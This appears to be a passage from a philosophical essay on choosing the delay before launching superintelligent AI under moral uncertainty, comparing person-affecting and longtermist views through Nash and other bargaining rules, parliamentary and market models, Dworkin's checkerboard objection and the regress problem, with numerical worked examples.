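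The person-affecting view loses little by waiting 4.4 years instead of eight months. Life expectancy falls by about 20 years out of 1,121, or 1.8%, while catastrophe risk falls from 18.6% to 12.6%. For the longtermist view, shortening the wait from 29 years to 24 lowers the chance of survival by only 0.16 percentage points and adds 82 years to each living person's life expectancy. Shortening it from 29 years to 20 lowers the chance of survival by 0.6 points and adds 152 years.

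This is a good argument against insisting on eight months. Even people with strong person-affecting convictions might give up 1.8% of their life expectancy to cut the risk of extinction by a third, and some would do it for their children alone. It gives much less support to a ten-year delay, in which the living lose almost 9%. A government could look for the delay at which each view loses the same share of its maximum. That delay is about eight years, when both lose about 6%. Equalising these shares gives a shorter delay than normalising by range, because the shares are measured from zero (everyone dead, or no surviving future) instead of from the worst delay on the list.

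The case for a longtermist concession depends on the same choice of scale as normalisation. A loss of 0.16 points is small relative to a 96% chance, but if the future holds 91 million life-years for each person now alive, that loss comes to about 140,000 life-years, while the living gain only 82. A longtermist who accepts the common unit will agree that the peak is flat but still refuse to move more than a few hours from it. The person-affecting concession holds up on either scale. This may be why delays of a few years are easier to defend than a cut from 29 years to ten.

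The argument also fails when a view's best option is to launch immediately. Its curve then slopes downwards from the start, so even the first month of waiting causes a real loss. At 10% yearly safety progress, this happens when the initial risk is below about 18.6%. With an initial risk of 5%, each living person loses about 25 expected life-years in the first year of waiting. A delay of 4.4 years lowers life expectancy by 8.4% and cuts the risk only from 5% to 3.1%. At an initial risk of 18%, just under the threshold, the loss in the first year is only about 2.8 life-years, so the argument weakens gradually as the risk falls.

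Averages can hide how much a delay harms some people. In the worked example, waiting 4.4 years would reduce the life expectancy of somebody with 20 expected years left by about 12%. Bostrom notes that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to people who are worse off, would generally favour shorter delays than the average suggests, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain.

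The value of a delay can also peak sharply, so that a small change in its length matters more. In Bostrom's multiphase model, the longtermist's favoured pause of 6.3 years ends exactly when safety progress drops. Ending it a year early would cut the chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points. In the smooth example, shortening the 29-year delay by a year would cut that chance by only 0.005 percentage points.

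## Where do bargaining rules put the delay?

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two people should share the gains from a deal when nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with the other's. A government choosing between eight months and 29 years of delay has a similar problem, because it has no agreed rate for converting expected life-years into chances of survival.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's bargaining solution to moral uncertainty. The decision maker imagines a representative for every moral view she gives any credence to, each caring only about how that view ranks the options, and works out what they would agree to.

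### The model

The representatives choose from a list of options, which includes lotteries between options. Each view scores every option for choiceworthiness on its own scale. The model also needs a disagreement point, meaning what each view is taken to get if the representatives fail to agree. With two views, the rule picks the option x that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ · (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂

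Here u₁(x) is the score of x on the first view, d₁ is that view's score at the disagreement point, and p₁ is the credence in that view. The terms in brackets are the two views' gains from agreeing. Nash's original rule has no exponents, so it gives both views equal weight.

Because the two views' gains are multiplied, an option that gives either view no gain scores zero. If the views have equal credence, any small change to the best option that raises one view's gain by 5% must lower the other's by at least about 5%. Otherwise the change would produce a higher score.

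Listing a view once with 40% credence gives the same result as listing it as two identical copies with 20% each, because the exponents add up. The favourite-theory rule lacks this advantage.

The model applies only to views that rank gambles by expected value, which excludes, for example, a theory that judges a gamble by its worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same restriction. *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of slides from a talk by Greaves, describes another problem. If you have any credence in a theory on which every option is equally good, that theory gains nothing from any agreement, so every product is zero and the rule can't choose. The obvious fix is to leave such theories out, although nothing in the formula itself justifies doing so.

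Moral views have no real disagreement point, such as the strike or lawsuit that people who bargain might face, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the task is to find one that makes the rule give sensible advice. They suggest three kinds. The first gives each view its worst result among the options. The second is a lottery in which each view gets its favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in it. The third is something outside the list of options, such as doing nothing. They find none of these uniquely compelling.

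### What the axioms require

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four requirements from which Nash derived his rule. Changing the units in which a bargainer measures gains should not change the outcome. The outcome should be Pareto-optimal. Bargainers with identical scores and fallbacks should do equally well. Removing an option should make no difference unless it is the one they would have chosen. Nash proved that only his rule satisfies all four. The version with credences as exponents gives up the third requirement, since it favours the view with more credence.

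The formula picks the same option whatever units or zero point are used. Counting life in days instead of years multiplies every option's score by the same factor. Starting the count from a different zero shifts each option's value and the disagreement score by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. This means nobody has to decide how many life-years a percentage point of survival is worth before applying the rule.

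The requirement about removing options is the most disputed. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook on game theory, suggested that someone whose best possible result gets worse might reasonably lower her aspirations and accept less. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built this idea into a different rule in 1975. Under theirs, each side gets the same share of the largest gain it could have had:

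(u₁(x) − d₁)/(best₁ − d₁) = (u₂(x) − d₂)/(best₂ − d₂)

This rule is also independent of units, because each fraction compares two gains on the same scale. It replaces Nash's fourth requirement with the condition that if new options improve one side's possibilities without raising the other side's best result, the first side never ends up worse off.

### The answer for the launch date

In the worked example, the worst result for people now alive between the two favoured delays is 692 expected life-years, from a 29-year wait. The worst result for the longtermist view is an 81.3% chance of a surviving future, from launching after eight months. With equal credences, Nash's rule multiplies the two views' gains over these worst results.

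| Delay (years) | Gain in life-years per person now alive | Gain in chance of a surviving future (points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 402 | 6.4 | 2,600 |
| 10.6 | 321 | 11.2 | 3,600 |
| 14.8 | 247 | 13.1 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 152 | 14.3 | 2,200 |

The product of the two gains is highest at a delay of about 10.6 years. After five years, another year would reduce the living's gain by less than 3% and raise the longtermist gain by well over 10%, so waiting longer raises the product. After twenty years, another year would reduce the living's gain by about 12% and raise the longtermist gain by about 1%. At 10.6 years, both changes are 5.3%.

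The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives 10.6 years, at which each view gets about 75% of its largest possible gain. The agreement is partly luck, because the example's curves happen to be nearly symmetrical once each view's gains are scaled from zero to one. Any delay from about eight to 13 years brings the product of the views' gains within 6% of its highest value, so the government's choice of ten years is practically as good as 10.6.

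Neither rule follows the extremes as closely as halving does:

| Yearly background risk | Longtermist's favoured delay (years) | Midpoint in years | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 29.0 | 14.8 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 50.8 | 25.7 | 14.0 | 13.8 |

When the background risk falls to 0.01%, the midpoint rises by almost 11 years and the Nash delay by a little over three. Most of the increase in the Nash delay comes from the change in the disagreement point. The worst date on the list is now 51 years instead of 29, which lowers the worst result for the living. If that result stayed at 692 life-years, the Nash delay would be only 10.9 years.

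Nash's rule would give a delay of about 11 months if the alternative to agreement were a launch today, and one of 5.8 years if it were a permanent ban.

An advocate can also move the disagreement point by changing the list of options. Suppose a law rules out delays of more than 20 years, which neither rule had chosen. If the disagreement point stays fixed, Nash's rule still gives 10.6 years, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 10.2 because the longtermist's best result is slightly worse. But if the disagreement point moves to the worst remaining result, the Nash delay drops to 8.6 years. Nash's fourth requirement does not prevent this, because it assumes that the disagreement point is fixed.

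### Unequal credences

A government that is 80% confident in the person-affecting view would wait 6.1 years under Nash's rule, and one that is 80% confident in longtermism would wait 16.2 years. Weighting the views by credence after equalising their ranges gave 4.1 and about 20 years in the same cases. Nash's rule stays closer to the middle because it heavily penalises leaving either view with almost no gain. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, and a logarithm falls steeply as a gain approaches zero.

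The difference is greatest when the credence in longtermism is tiny. With 1% credence and a future of 10^16 lives counted in ordinary life-years, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a delay of almost 29 years, while Nash's rule gives 1.8 years. Multiplying the number of future lives by a million wouldn't change the delay under Nash's rule, because it would only change the units of the longtermist's utility.

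Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that the rule can still be fanatical. Suppose there are two options, each theory prefers a different one by one unit, and you have only 1% credence in the second theory. Suppose also that the fallback is no worse for the second theory than its less-favoured option, but is more than 99 units worse for the first theory than its own less-favoured option. Nash's rule then picks the second theory's preferred option outright, because a party that would lose so much if bargaining failed will accept almost any deal. The worked example is not close to this case, even if the fallback is a permanent ban.

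### When Nash's rule splits the difference

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove (Proposition 1) that with just two options and lotteries between them, if each view's fallback is its less-favoured option, Nash's rule gives each view's favourite a probability equal to the credence in that view. Both views can be rescaled so that the worse option scores 0 and the better one scores 1. If the first view's favourite has probability λ, the two gains are then λ and 1 − λ. With credence p in the first view, the product λ^p · (1 − λ)^(1−p) is largest when λ = p.

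The same proof applies to anything divisible with linear trade-offs. If every year of waiting harmed the living by the same amount and made humanity safer by the same amount, the rule would give a delay of 14.8 years with equal credences, which is the midpoint in years, and 6.3 years with 80% credence in the person-affecting view, which is the weighted average. So there is a principled reason to halve years in particular when each view values every year the same, but in the example they don't.

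In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Example 4, the trade-off between two theories is nonlinear. One option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.7 on both. For any credence between 30% and 70%, Nash's rule picks the third option with certainty. A coin toss between the other two would give each theory only 0.5 on average. When one option nearly satisfies both theories' representatives, small differences in credence don't change the choice.

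This is also how the size of the stakes can affect the result of a rule that never compares units. The longtermist cares much more, by her own standards, about the fifth year of waiting than the twenty-fifth, and the rule's result reflects that. With only two options there is no such difference to compare, so the size of the stakes has no effect. In Greaves's example, you are 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Greaves's slides use the credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point, and with only two options Nash's rule never moves away from it. The rule therefore has you eat meat with a probability of 90%, however grave the wrong would be. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably have you refrain.

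### Splitting the pot or tossing a coin

Many people want James, the donor torn between a charity for the poor and one for animals, to divide his money. Nash's rule supports this even if every pound does equal good. But it equally supports tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner, because it depends only on each theory's average result, which is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as content with the coin. They conclude that either extra pounds bring diminishing returns, which maximising expected choiceworthiness already takes into account, or splitting isn't better.

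They reject the defence that if thousands of donors each toss a coin, the money as a whole gets split anyway, because it uses a rule for handling moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination between people. The defence doesn't apply to launch dates, since there is only one launch.

Allowing a coin toss matters in some versions of the launch problem but not in others. In the worked example, a fixed delay beats the toss on both views, so Nash's rule doesn't select the toss. If the trade-off were a straight line, the rule would rank waiting 14.8 years equal to tossing a coin between eight months and 29 years. In the 12-year safety programme that brings its benefit only on the last day, it would rank a fair toss strictly above both launching at once and waiting. That ranking violates the independence axiom. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because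 any real rival to maximising expected choiceworthiness must violate one of the expected-utility axioms.

Nash's rule guards against a policy that is poor on average by one view's standards. It does not guard against a policy that is good on average by every view's standards but might turn out terribly, so it may not provide the caution wanted by people who like a middle option because it avoids disaster.

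### Parliaments and marketplaces

Bostrom suggested the moral parliament before anyone applied Nash's rule to moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace the idea to 2006. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Under this rule, a theory's delegates can't guarantee the outcome with 51% of the seats, whereas under majority rule they could.

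If delegates failed to agree on a launch date, a fair lottery would choose between a delay of eight months and one of 29 years. Many fixed delays are better than that lottery on both views, so the delegates would have good reason to agree on one before the vote. The procedure doesn't determine which one. Nash's rule is one way to choose, and with the lottery as the disagreement point it again gives 10.6 years.

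Others use a market as the model. In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), you divide your money and time among imaginary agents in proportion to your credence in their theories, and the agents may spend their shares or trade. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also gives theories shares and lets them make contracts with one another, including contracts about the future. If one agent would pay for fertility treatment and another for contraception, their spending would cancel out, so both may prefer to buy malaria nets together. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule to settle such contracts, and their disagreement point is the outcome where everyone spends their own share.

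Markets need something to divide, and a launch date isn't divisible. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose instead that each moral view hold a lottery ticket for the decision, which it can trade by contract. In their example, ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries are in another. The first view values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and the second values it a quarter as much. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first view and 5 on the second. Leaving both open, which saves some of each, scores 16 and 8. If the two views have equal credence, the lottery is worth 15 to the first and 7.5 to the second, so both do better under a contract to leave the shafts open.

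If no contract is possible, the proposal has two versions. In the first, the decision maker lets the lottery run. In the second, she takes the option most likely to win it. The three philosophers disagree about the first version. One finds randomising plausible even when the choice is whether to push a man in front of a trolley, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The second version has a problem they don't dwell on, the same sudden jump that made the favourite-theory rule hard to accept. In the 12-year safety programme, where nothing beats the lottery for both views, a government with 51% credence in the person-affecting view would launch at once, and one with 49% would wait 12 years.

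### One issue at a time, or everything together?

Plant also lets the imaginary agents trade across decisions. The agent who cares a great deal about not eating meat gets her way at dinner, and the other gets a concession later. The idea is attractive because real negotiators do this constantly, but it makes the answer to one question depend on which other decisions are being negotiated.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the point with Jenny, who gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people nearby or to reducing the risk of extinction. The utilitarian theory makes it slightly better to kill one than to let two die, but cares much more about extinction. The common-sense theory slightly favours the homeless and cares much more about not killing. The combined scores,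 with the utilitarian theory first, are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny settles the two questions separately, under Nash's rule she tosses a fair coin for each. Her average score is zero on both theories, and a quarter of the time she ends up killing someone and supporting the homeless, which scores −9 on both. If she settles them together, under the same rule she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which scores +9 on both.

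The same thing happens with the pace of AI. Suppose the government in the worked example also has a fund that can pay for health care or for shelters where some people might survive a failed launch. Spending it all on health care adds 15 expected life-years for each person now alive, while spending it all on shelters adds three percentage points to the chance of a surviving future. The government can split the money in any proportion, and for simplicity these effects don't depend on the launch date.

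If the delay and the money are settled separately, Nash's rule gives a 10.6-year delay and half the money for each purpose. People now alive can then expect about 1,021 life-years, and the chance of a surviving future is 94.0%. If they are settled together, all the money goes to shelters and the delay falls to 9.7 years, even though nothing about AI has changed. Life expectancy rises to 1,028 life-years and the chance of a surviving future to 94.9%. Both views do better because the living lose much less when safety comes from shelters than when it comes from delay.

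Hänni and Popper attribute the problem to changing weights. Any single Nash choice is also the best option under some weighted sum of the views, but the weights differ from one decision to the next. Here the separate bargain over the launch date values a percentage point of survival at about 29 life-years, while the one over the fund values it at five. A government that bargained this way would be willing to give up nearly six times as many life-years for the same gain in survival in one ministry as in another.

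Maximising a weighted sum gives the same answer whether the government makes the decisions together or separately. At a fixed rate of 29 life-years a point, the government waits 10.6 years and puts all the money into shelters.

Bargaining over everything would remove the inconsistency, but nobody can list every decision a government will face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore regard any smaller list as arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right list contains the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions at once, so she should. That seems right for Jenny, but a government is a harder case because what it can decide at one sitting depends on its committees, its calendar and whoever sets the agenda. An advocate who wanted a shorter delay would have good reason to get the shelters onto that agenda.

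### Freedom from units or freedom from scope

Kalai's proportional rule, published in 1977, deals with part of this problem. The parties move away from the disagreement point with their gains in a fixed ratio, such as one to one, until they can go no further. Kalai proved that, given some mild conditions, only rules of this kind let parties bargain in steps without changing the outcome. The parties can reach a deal within a limited set of options, then negotiate over a larger set that includes them, with the first deal as their fallback. They get the same result as if they had negotiated over the larger set from the start.

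To apply this to the launch date, let 29 life-years per living person count as equal to one percentage point of survival, and keep that rate throughout. The rules then give these results for the delay and the fund:

| How the government settles the two issues | Nash's rule | Kalai's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with no reopening | 10.6 years, 50% to shelters | 10.6 years, 15% to shelters |
| Delay first, then both, with the first deal as fallback | 8.6 years, 100% to shelters | 8.2 years, 100% to shelters |
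| Both at once | 9.7 years, 100% to shelters | 8.2 years, 100% to shelters |

Under Nash's bargaining rule, negotiating in stages changes the delay by about a year. Under Kalai's rule, it makes no difference as long as the parties can reopen the first deal. If they can't, the delay stays at 10.6 years and both are worse off.

Kalai's rule needs a common scale because, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, its result depends on the units used. A one-to-one ratio of gains means nothing until somebody decides what counts as one unit on each view. Suppose the government counts every future life-year equally with a present one and expects 10^16 future lives. Equal gains then put the launch about two hours after the person-affecting view's favoured date, because a two-hour delay gives the longtermist view as much as the living could ever gain. Kalai's rule would give a delay of 10.6 years only with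 a ratio of about 32,000 to one, the same ratio that maximising expected choiceworthiness needed.

Micha Perles and Michael Maschler proposed another rule in 1981. Like Nash's, it gives the same result whatever units are used to measure each party's gains. The parties start from their opposite favourites and make matched concessions until they meet, which in the worked example is also at about 10.6 years. The rule's distinctive property is that neither party can lose by settling two separate issues together instead of one at a time.

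Nash's rule doesn't guarantee that. In a version of the example where spending the fund on health care adds 40 life-years and spending it on shelters adds only one percentage point to the chance of a surviving future, that chance is 93.0% if the parties settle the two issues separately. If they settle them together, all the money goes to health care, the delay lengthens only to 11.1 years, and the chance is 92.7%, while the living gain about 12 life-years each. A longtermist negotiator who foresaw this would insist on separate talks.

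The Perles–Maschler rule would remove her objection, but the delay could still depend on whether the talks were joint or separate. The rule also works only for two parties, since Perles later showed that no rule for three parties has all its properties. So the talks couldn't include a third party, such as the person who would give up a tenth of her life expectancy for future generations.

Under Kalai's theorem, a government can have a rule that needs no exchange rate between the views, or one that gives the same delay however the talks are staged, but not both. The first kind of rule gives some influence to whoever drafts the agenda, and the second gives a great deal to whoever sets the exchange rate.

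### Two verdicts from the same authors

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the one that equalises the spread of each view's scores. Their reasons were its indifference between splitting and tossing a coin, and its dependence on which decisions are grouped together. They thought the best case for bargaining was its greater resistance to fanaticism, if fanaticism is a fault. The working paper's abstract states the same conclusion.

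By the time their article appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt called it an open question which approach is better. Plant had by then tentatively sided with bargaining, largely because it resists fanaticism and justifies splitting.

The disagreement over the launch date is about whether the two views' values can be measured in the same unit. Someone who accepts that a year of life is worth the same whoever lives it already has an exchange rate, so she has little reason to use a rule designed to work without one. Someone who rejects this can get a delay of about ten years from the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or Perles–Maschler rule, but she has to defend the rule, the disagreement point and the agenda.

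## Does either view's own reasoning support an intermediate delay?

Negotiators can settle on a ten-year delay even if none of them believes that ten years is right. If the person-affecting view is true, waiting past the eighth month is a mistake. In the worked example, about a fifth of the people now alive die between the eighth month and the tenth year. The launch becomes safer over that time, but not by enough to offset those deaths, so a living person's chance of reaching the launch and surviving it falls from 80% to 72%.

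If the longtermist view is true, launching in year ten is also a mistake. A launch that year has a 7% chance of killing everyone, and another 19 years of work would cut that to under 1%. Launching in year ten instead of year 29 lowers the chance of a surviving future by about four percentage points. If that future would hold 10^16 lives, the expected loss is roughly 400 trillion lives. A government that plans to wait ten years therefore knows in advance that its date is wrong under both views.

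Deriving the number carefully doesn't answer this objection. Nash's rule gives 10.6 years by a respectable argument, but no one who held only one of the two views would choose that delay if the decision were hers alone.

### Is a ten-year delay a checkerboard law?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar complaint about legislation in *Law's Empire* (1986). Suppose a country is divided over abortion, and its parliament bans abortion for women born in even years and permits it for women born in odd ones. Dworkin called such laws "checkerboard" statutes. He thought nearly everyone would reject them, and that the usual political ideals don't explain why. Someone who believes abortion is a grave wrong should prefer a law that prevents half the wrongs to one that prevents none. The law doesn't seem unfair either, since each side gets part of what it wants.

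Dworkin argues that a checkerboard law violates integrity, the requirement that a state act on one coherent set of principles. The state has to rely on a principle to justify half of what it does and reject the same principle to justify the other half. Dworkin accepts that people who disagree about justice must sometimes compromise, but he wants them to do so externally, by bargaining over which scheme of principles to adopt, and not internally, by adopting a scheme that is itself a mixture.

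In her reply, *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally* (2003), Samantha Besson questions whether people who disagree about justice, but often still need a single rule, should have to limit themselves to external compromise. She separates tolerable compromises of principle from intolerable ones. Robert Westmoreland disputes a different step, the claim that only integrity condemns checkerboard laws. If he is right, and ordinary equal treatment already rules out sorting women by their year of birth, the abortion example is weak evidence against compromises that treat everyone alike.

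A single launch date treats everyone alike. Somebody will die the day before launch and somebody else will be saved the day after, but that is true of any date, including the two the views favour. An exemption for military laboratories would be closer to Dworkin's example, because the same dangerous work would be legal in one building and illegal in the next.

The worry about incoherence is harder to dismiss, but a government can consistently favour an intermediate delay. Waiting more than eight months is justified only if it gives some weight to people who may never exist, and ending the delay before 29 years is justified only if it gives them less weight than longtermists do. If raising the chance that humanity survives by one percentage point is worth about 26 expected life-years per living person, a ten-year delay is best. Some people might hold that principle or one like it. For example,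 a person willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy for future generations would favour 11 years.

The 12-year safety programme is different because it makes launch safer only on its last day. Whatever positive weight each view gets, waiting six years is never the best choice. A government that waited six years would rely on the case for safety to justify starting the wait, then abandon it to justify stopping, so Dworkin's objection applies in full.

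The checkerboard objection also applies to some combinations of policies. If a government bargains separately over the launch date and the shelters, and so values the same gain in survival at two different rates, the two policies together form a checkerboard. But every date between eight months and 29 years is best at some rate, so a launch date considered alone easily passes Dworkin's test. The test becomes demanding only if the government has to use the same rate elsewhere.

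Integrity also has a drawback. It would call for an external compromise, which means choosing between the two views, perhaps by a vote, and then following the winner's date exactly. If each side has an even chance of winning, that is worse on both views than a fixed delay of ten years. Dworkin might not insist on integrity here, because he thought arbitrary lines were acceptable on matters of policy, such as a rule that bans parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. By policy he meant the pursuit of collective goals as opposed to individual rights, and expected life-years and the chance of a surviving future are both collective goals. Haggstrom's demand that nobody launch without the consent of most of the world's population is closer to a claim about rights, and an intermediate position on that would be much harder to defend.

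### Can a date that is surely wrong be the right choice?

It can be sensible to choose an option that is certain not to be the best. In *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991), the philosopher Frank Jackson describes a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One would relieve it partially. Of the other two, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first, although she knows one of the others would be better.

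Launch dates have the same structure when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose a government holds only the person-affecting view and doesn't know whether the initial catastrophe risk is 20% or 50%. With 10% yearly safety progress, the best delay is eight months if the risk is 20% and 9.4 years if it is 50%. If the two are equally likely, the best delay is six years, though it is not the best delay for either risk. Compared with the best delay for each risk, waiting six years loses each living person about 38 expected life-years if the risk is 20% and about 19 if it is 50%. Launching after eight months would lose about 174 if the risk is 50%. The six-year delay isn't unprincipled just because neither estimate supports it on its own.

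Defenders of intermediate delays want to treat moral uncertainty in the same way, but several philosophers deny that they can. Elizabeth Harman argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) that if people's moral beliefs determined how they ought to act, someone convinced of a terrible moral view would be blameless for acting on it. She thinks such people are to blame. On her account, what a person ought to do depends on which moral view is true and on the evidence about non-moral facts, not on how confident the person is in any moral view.

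In *Running Risks Morally* (2014) and later in his book *Normative Externalism* (2019), Brian Weatherson objects to the motive behind acting on moral uncertainty. He argues that good people care about their friends, strangers in pain and keeping their word. Someone who acts on moral uncertainty seems to care about the more abstract goal of doing whatever turns out to be right, which Weatherson regards as a kind of fetish.

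In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Brian Hedden criticises maximising expected choiceworthiness, the rule discussed in the last two sections, which he calls MITE ("maximise intertheoretic expectation"). He argues that there is no good way to compare values across moral theories and that some theories don't fit the numerical form the rule requires. He concludes that what we ought to do depends on our factual uncertainty but not on our moral uncertainty.

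On all three accounts, a government should wait eight months if the person-affecting view is true and 29 years if the longtermist view is. Ten years could be right only if the true moral view weighs living people and later generations in the right proportion. A minister who cares directly about both would escape Weatherson's charge, because she isn't thinking about rightness in the abstract, but she would then hold a mixed view.

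These objections don't seem equally strong against a government. Harman's argument is about blame, but a person who is to blame for missing the moral truth could still choose better or worse given what she misses. Weatherson's is about the character of individuals, and it's not obvious that citizens want ministers to act from spontaneous affection. Hedden's point about comparison is weaker for these two views than for most pairs, since both count the life-years of existing people, and bargaining rules don't need a comparison. That leaves his denial that any important sense of "ought" depends on moral credences. Saying that a minister needs advice she can follow doesn't refute it, because Hedden could reply that some duties are hard to discover.

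### Accepting a rule that sometimes goes against you

None of this applies to two factions that are each sure of their own view, but they may still have reasons to adopt a rule that produces a date neither likes. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), contrasted a modus vivendi, a truce that each side would break if it became strong enough, with an agreement that each side can affirm from within its own outlook. The rule answers the charge of arbitrariness only if the reasons for it come from what each view already values.

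Insurance is the clearest of these. Suppose an election will give one faction complete control over the launch date, but the factions can agree beforehand to a fixed ten-year delay instead. If the longtermists' chance of winning is below about 72%, the fixed delay gives a better chance of a surviving future than the election does. If it is above about 23%, the fixed delay also gives the living more expected life-years. Between those figures, both factions do better with the delay by their own measures, even if neither doubts its own view. If the longtermists were 90% likely to win, ten years would be too short to attract them, but a 20-year delay would still be better than the election for both factions.

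Avoiding conflict is a similar reason for longtermists to accept an intermediate delay. Suppose that holding out for 29 years would provoke secret projects and conflict over computer chips, raising the background risk from 0.1% to about 0.8% a year. The longtermist view would then itself favour a ten-year delay. An agreed ten-year delay that kept the background risk at 0.1% would be better still, so longtermists would have a reason to sign even if they gave their opponents' opinion no weight. The argument works only if the threat of conflict is real, and it rewards whichever side is more willing to cause trouble.

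Reciprocity gives less support for an intermediate delay. Only the people who hold a moral view, not the view itself, can return a favour, and they would have to do so on another question because there is only one launch.

A longtermist who appeals to humility, saying that she may be wrong about future people, is no longer reasoning purely as a longtermist, because V(t), the chance of a surviving future, doesn't include the possibility that V(t) is the wrong thing to maximise. Her doubt might justify a shorter delay, but it does so by lowering her credence in longtermism, which brings back the dispute with Harman, Weatherson and Hedden.

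The insurance and peace reasons apply when the factions make the agreement, but they may no longer apply when it is time to carry it out. Launching in year ten gives a 93.0% chance of a surviving future, while waiting another 19 years raises it to 97.2%. If longtermists hold power in year ten, they will want to reopen the deal. Whether they should keep it depends on considerations outside V(t), such as the value of being trusted in later negotiations or a duty to keep promises. The other faction will be tempted to reopen the deal sooner, once the eighth month has passed.

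### Is the rule a third moral view?

Another form of the charge is that the compromise rule is just one more moral view. A rule that adds up expected life-years and chances of survival, with fixed weights, ranks delays exactly as a pluralist who cared about both would. If so, the government has taken a third side in the dispute rather than found a neutral way to settle it.

Nash's rule and pluralism respond differently to new arguments. Suppose they raise a government's credence in the person-affecting view from 50% to 80%. Under Nash's rule, its delay becomes shorter. A convinced pluralist has no reason to change her date, since other people's arguments for a different view don't alter what she thinks a future life is worth. So the rule isn't a first-order view about whose lives count, but it is still a claim about how to act, and someone may reject it.

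A government that is 80% confident in the person-affecting view would launch after eight months if it followed its favourite theory, after 4.1 years if it equalised the ranges of the two views' scores, and after 6.1 years under Nash's rule. If it is unsure which rule is correct, it seems to need a second rule for choosing between them, then a third for choosing between the possible second rules, and so on. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli described this regress in the title of a 2014 paper, *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do…*.

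Philip Trammell shows in *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty* (2021) that the regress can be harmless. If every rule assigns numerical scores and a few fairly weak conditions hold, the scores at higher and higher levels converge.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. In the worked example, a five-year delay gives the person-affecting view about 94% of its largest possible gain and the longtermist view about 43%. With equal credences, one rule scores the delay at 0.685, the ordinary average of these figures. Nash's rule in effect uses their geometric average, the square root of their product, which is 0.636. Someone torn equally between the rules can apply each rule to those two scores, which gives 0.661 and 0.660. One more round makes the difference too small to matter, and the same procedure gives every other delay a settled score.

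The scores converge because both rules take some kind of average on a shared scale, so each round narrows the gap. Harman's position offers no such score, so a government with some credence in the claim that its credences are irrelevant can't include that claim in the procedure. Her supporters can fairly say that everyone stops the regress somewhere, and that they stop it at the start. But stopping there is a drawback for a government that must set a date without knowing which moral view is true.

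### When the views agree unaided

The person-affecting view and the longtermist view can each support an intermediate delay on their own reasoning. If both do, they converge without either side making a concession. The charge that an intermediate pace is an arbitrary midpoint rests on the assumption that the person-affecting view favours a short delay and the longtermist view a long one.

With a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, Bostrom's basic person-affecting model gives a delay of 9.4 years, close to the government's ten. Discounting future life by 3% a year lengthens the delay to 11.3 years, and a 5% rate lengthens it to 12.5. Discounting gives less reason to hurry because it lowers the value of life after a successful launch. At 3%, the 1,400 years after launch are worth only about 33 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. If life after launch is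 also twice as good as life now, the delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and adding risk aversion raises it to 8.4.

Under some combinations of assumptions, the person-affecting view favors delays as long as those a longtermist would choose. In Bostrom's basic model, with the same 50% risk but only 1% yearly safety progress, the best choice is to launch at once, but adding a 3% discount rate makes the best choice a delay of 29.1 years. He also imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

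Bostrom also rejects the argument for patience that people gain little from living past about seventy. If that were true, a thousand-year life would offer little extra benefit, while a launch that killed the young would cause a great loss. He thinks the intuition comes from the miseries of old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He also guesses that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents.

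The delay the longtermist view supports can also change, depending mainly on the estimate of background risk. The table gives the delay each view supports under several sets of assumptions.

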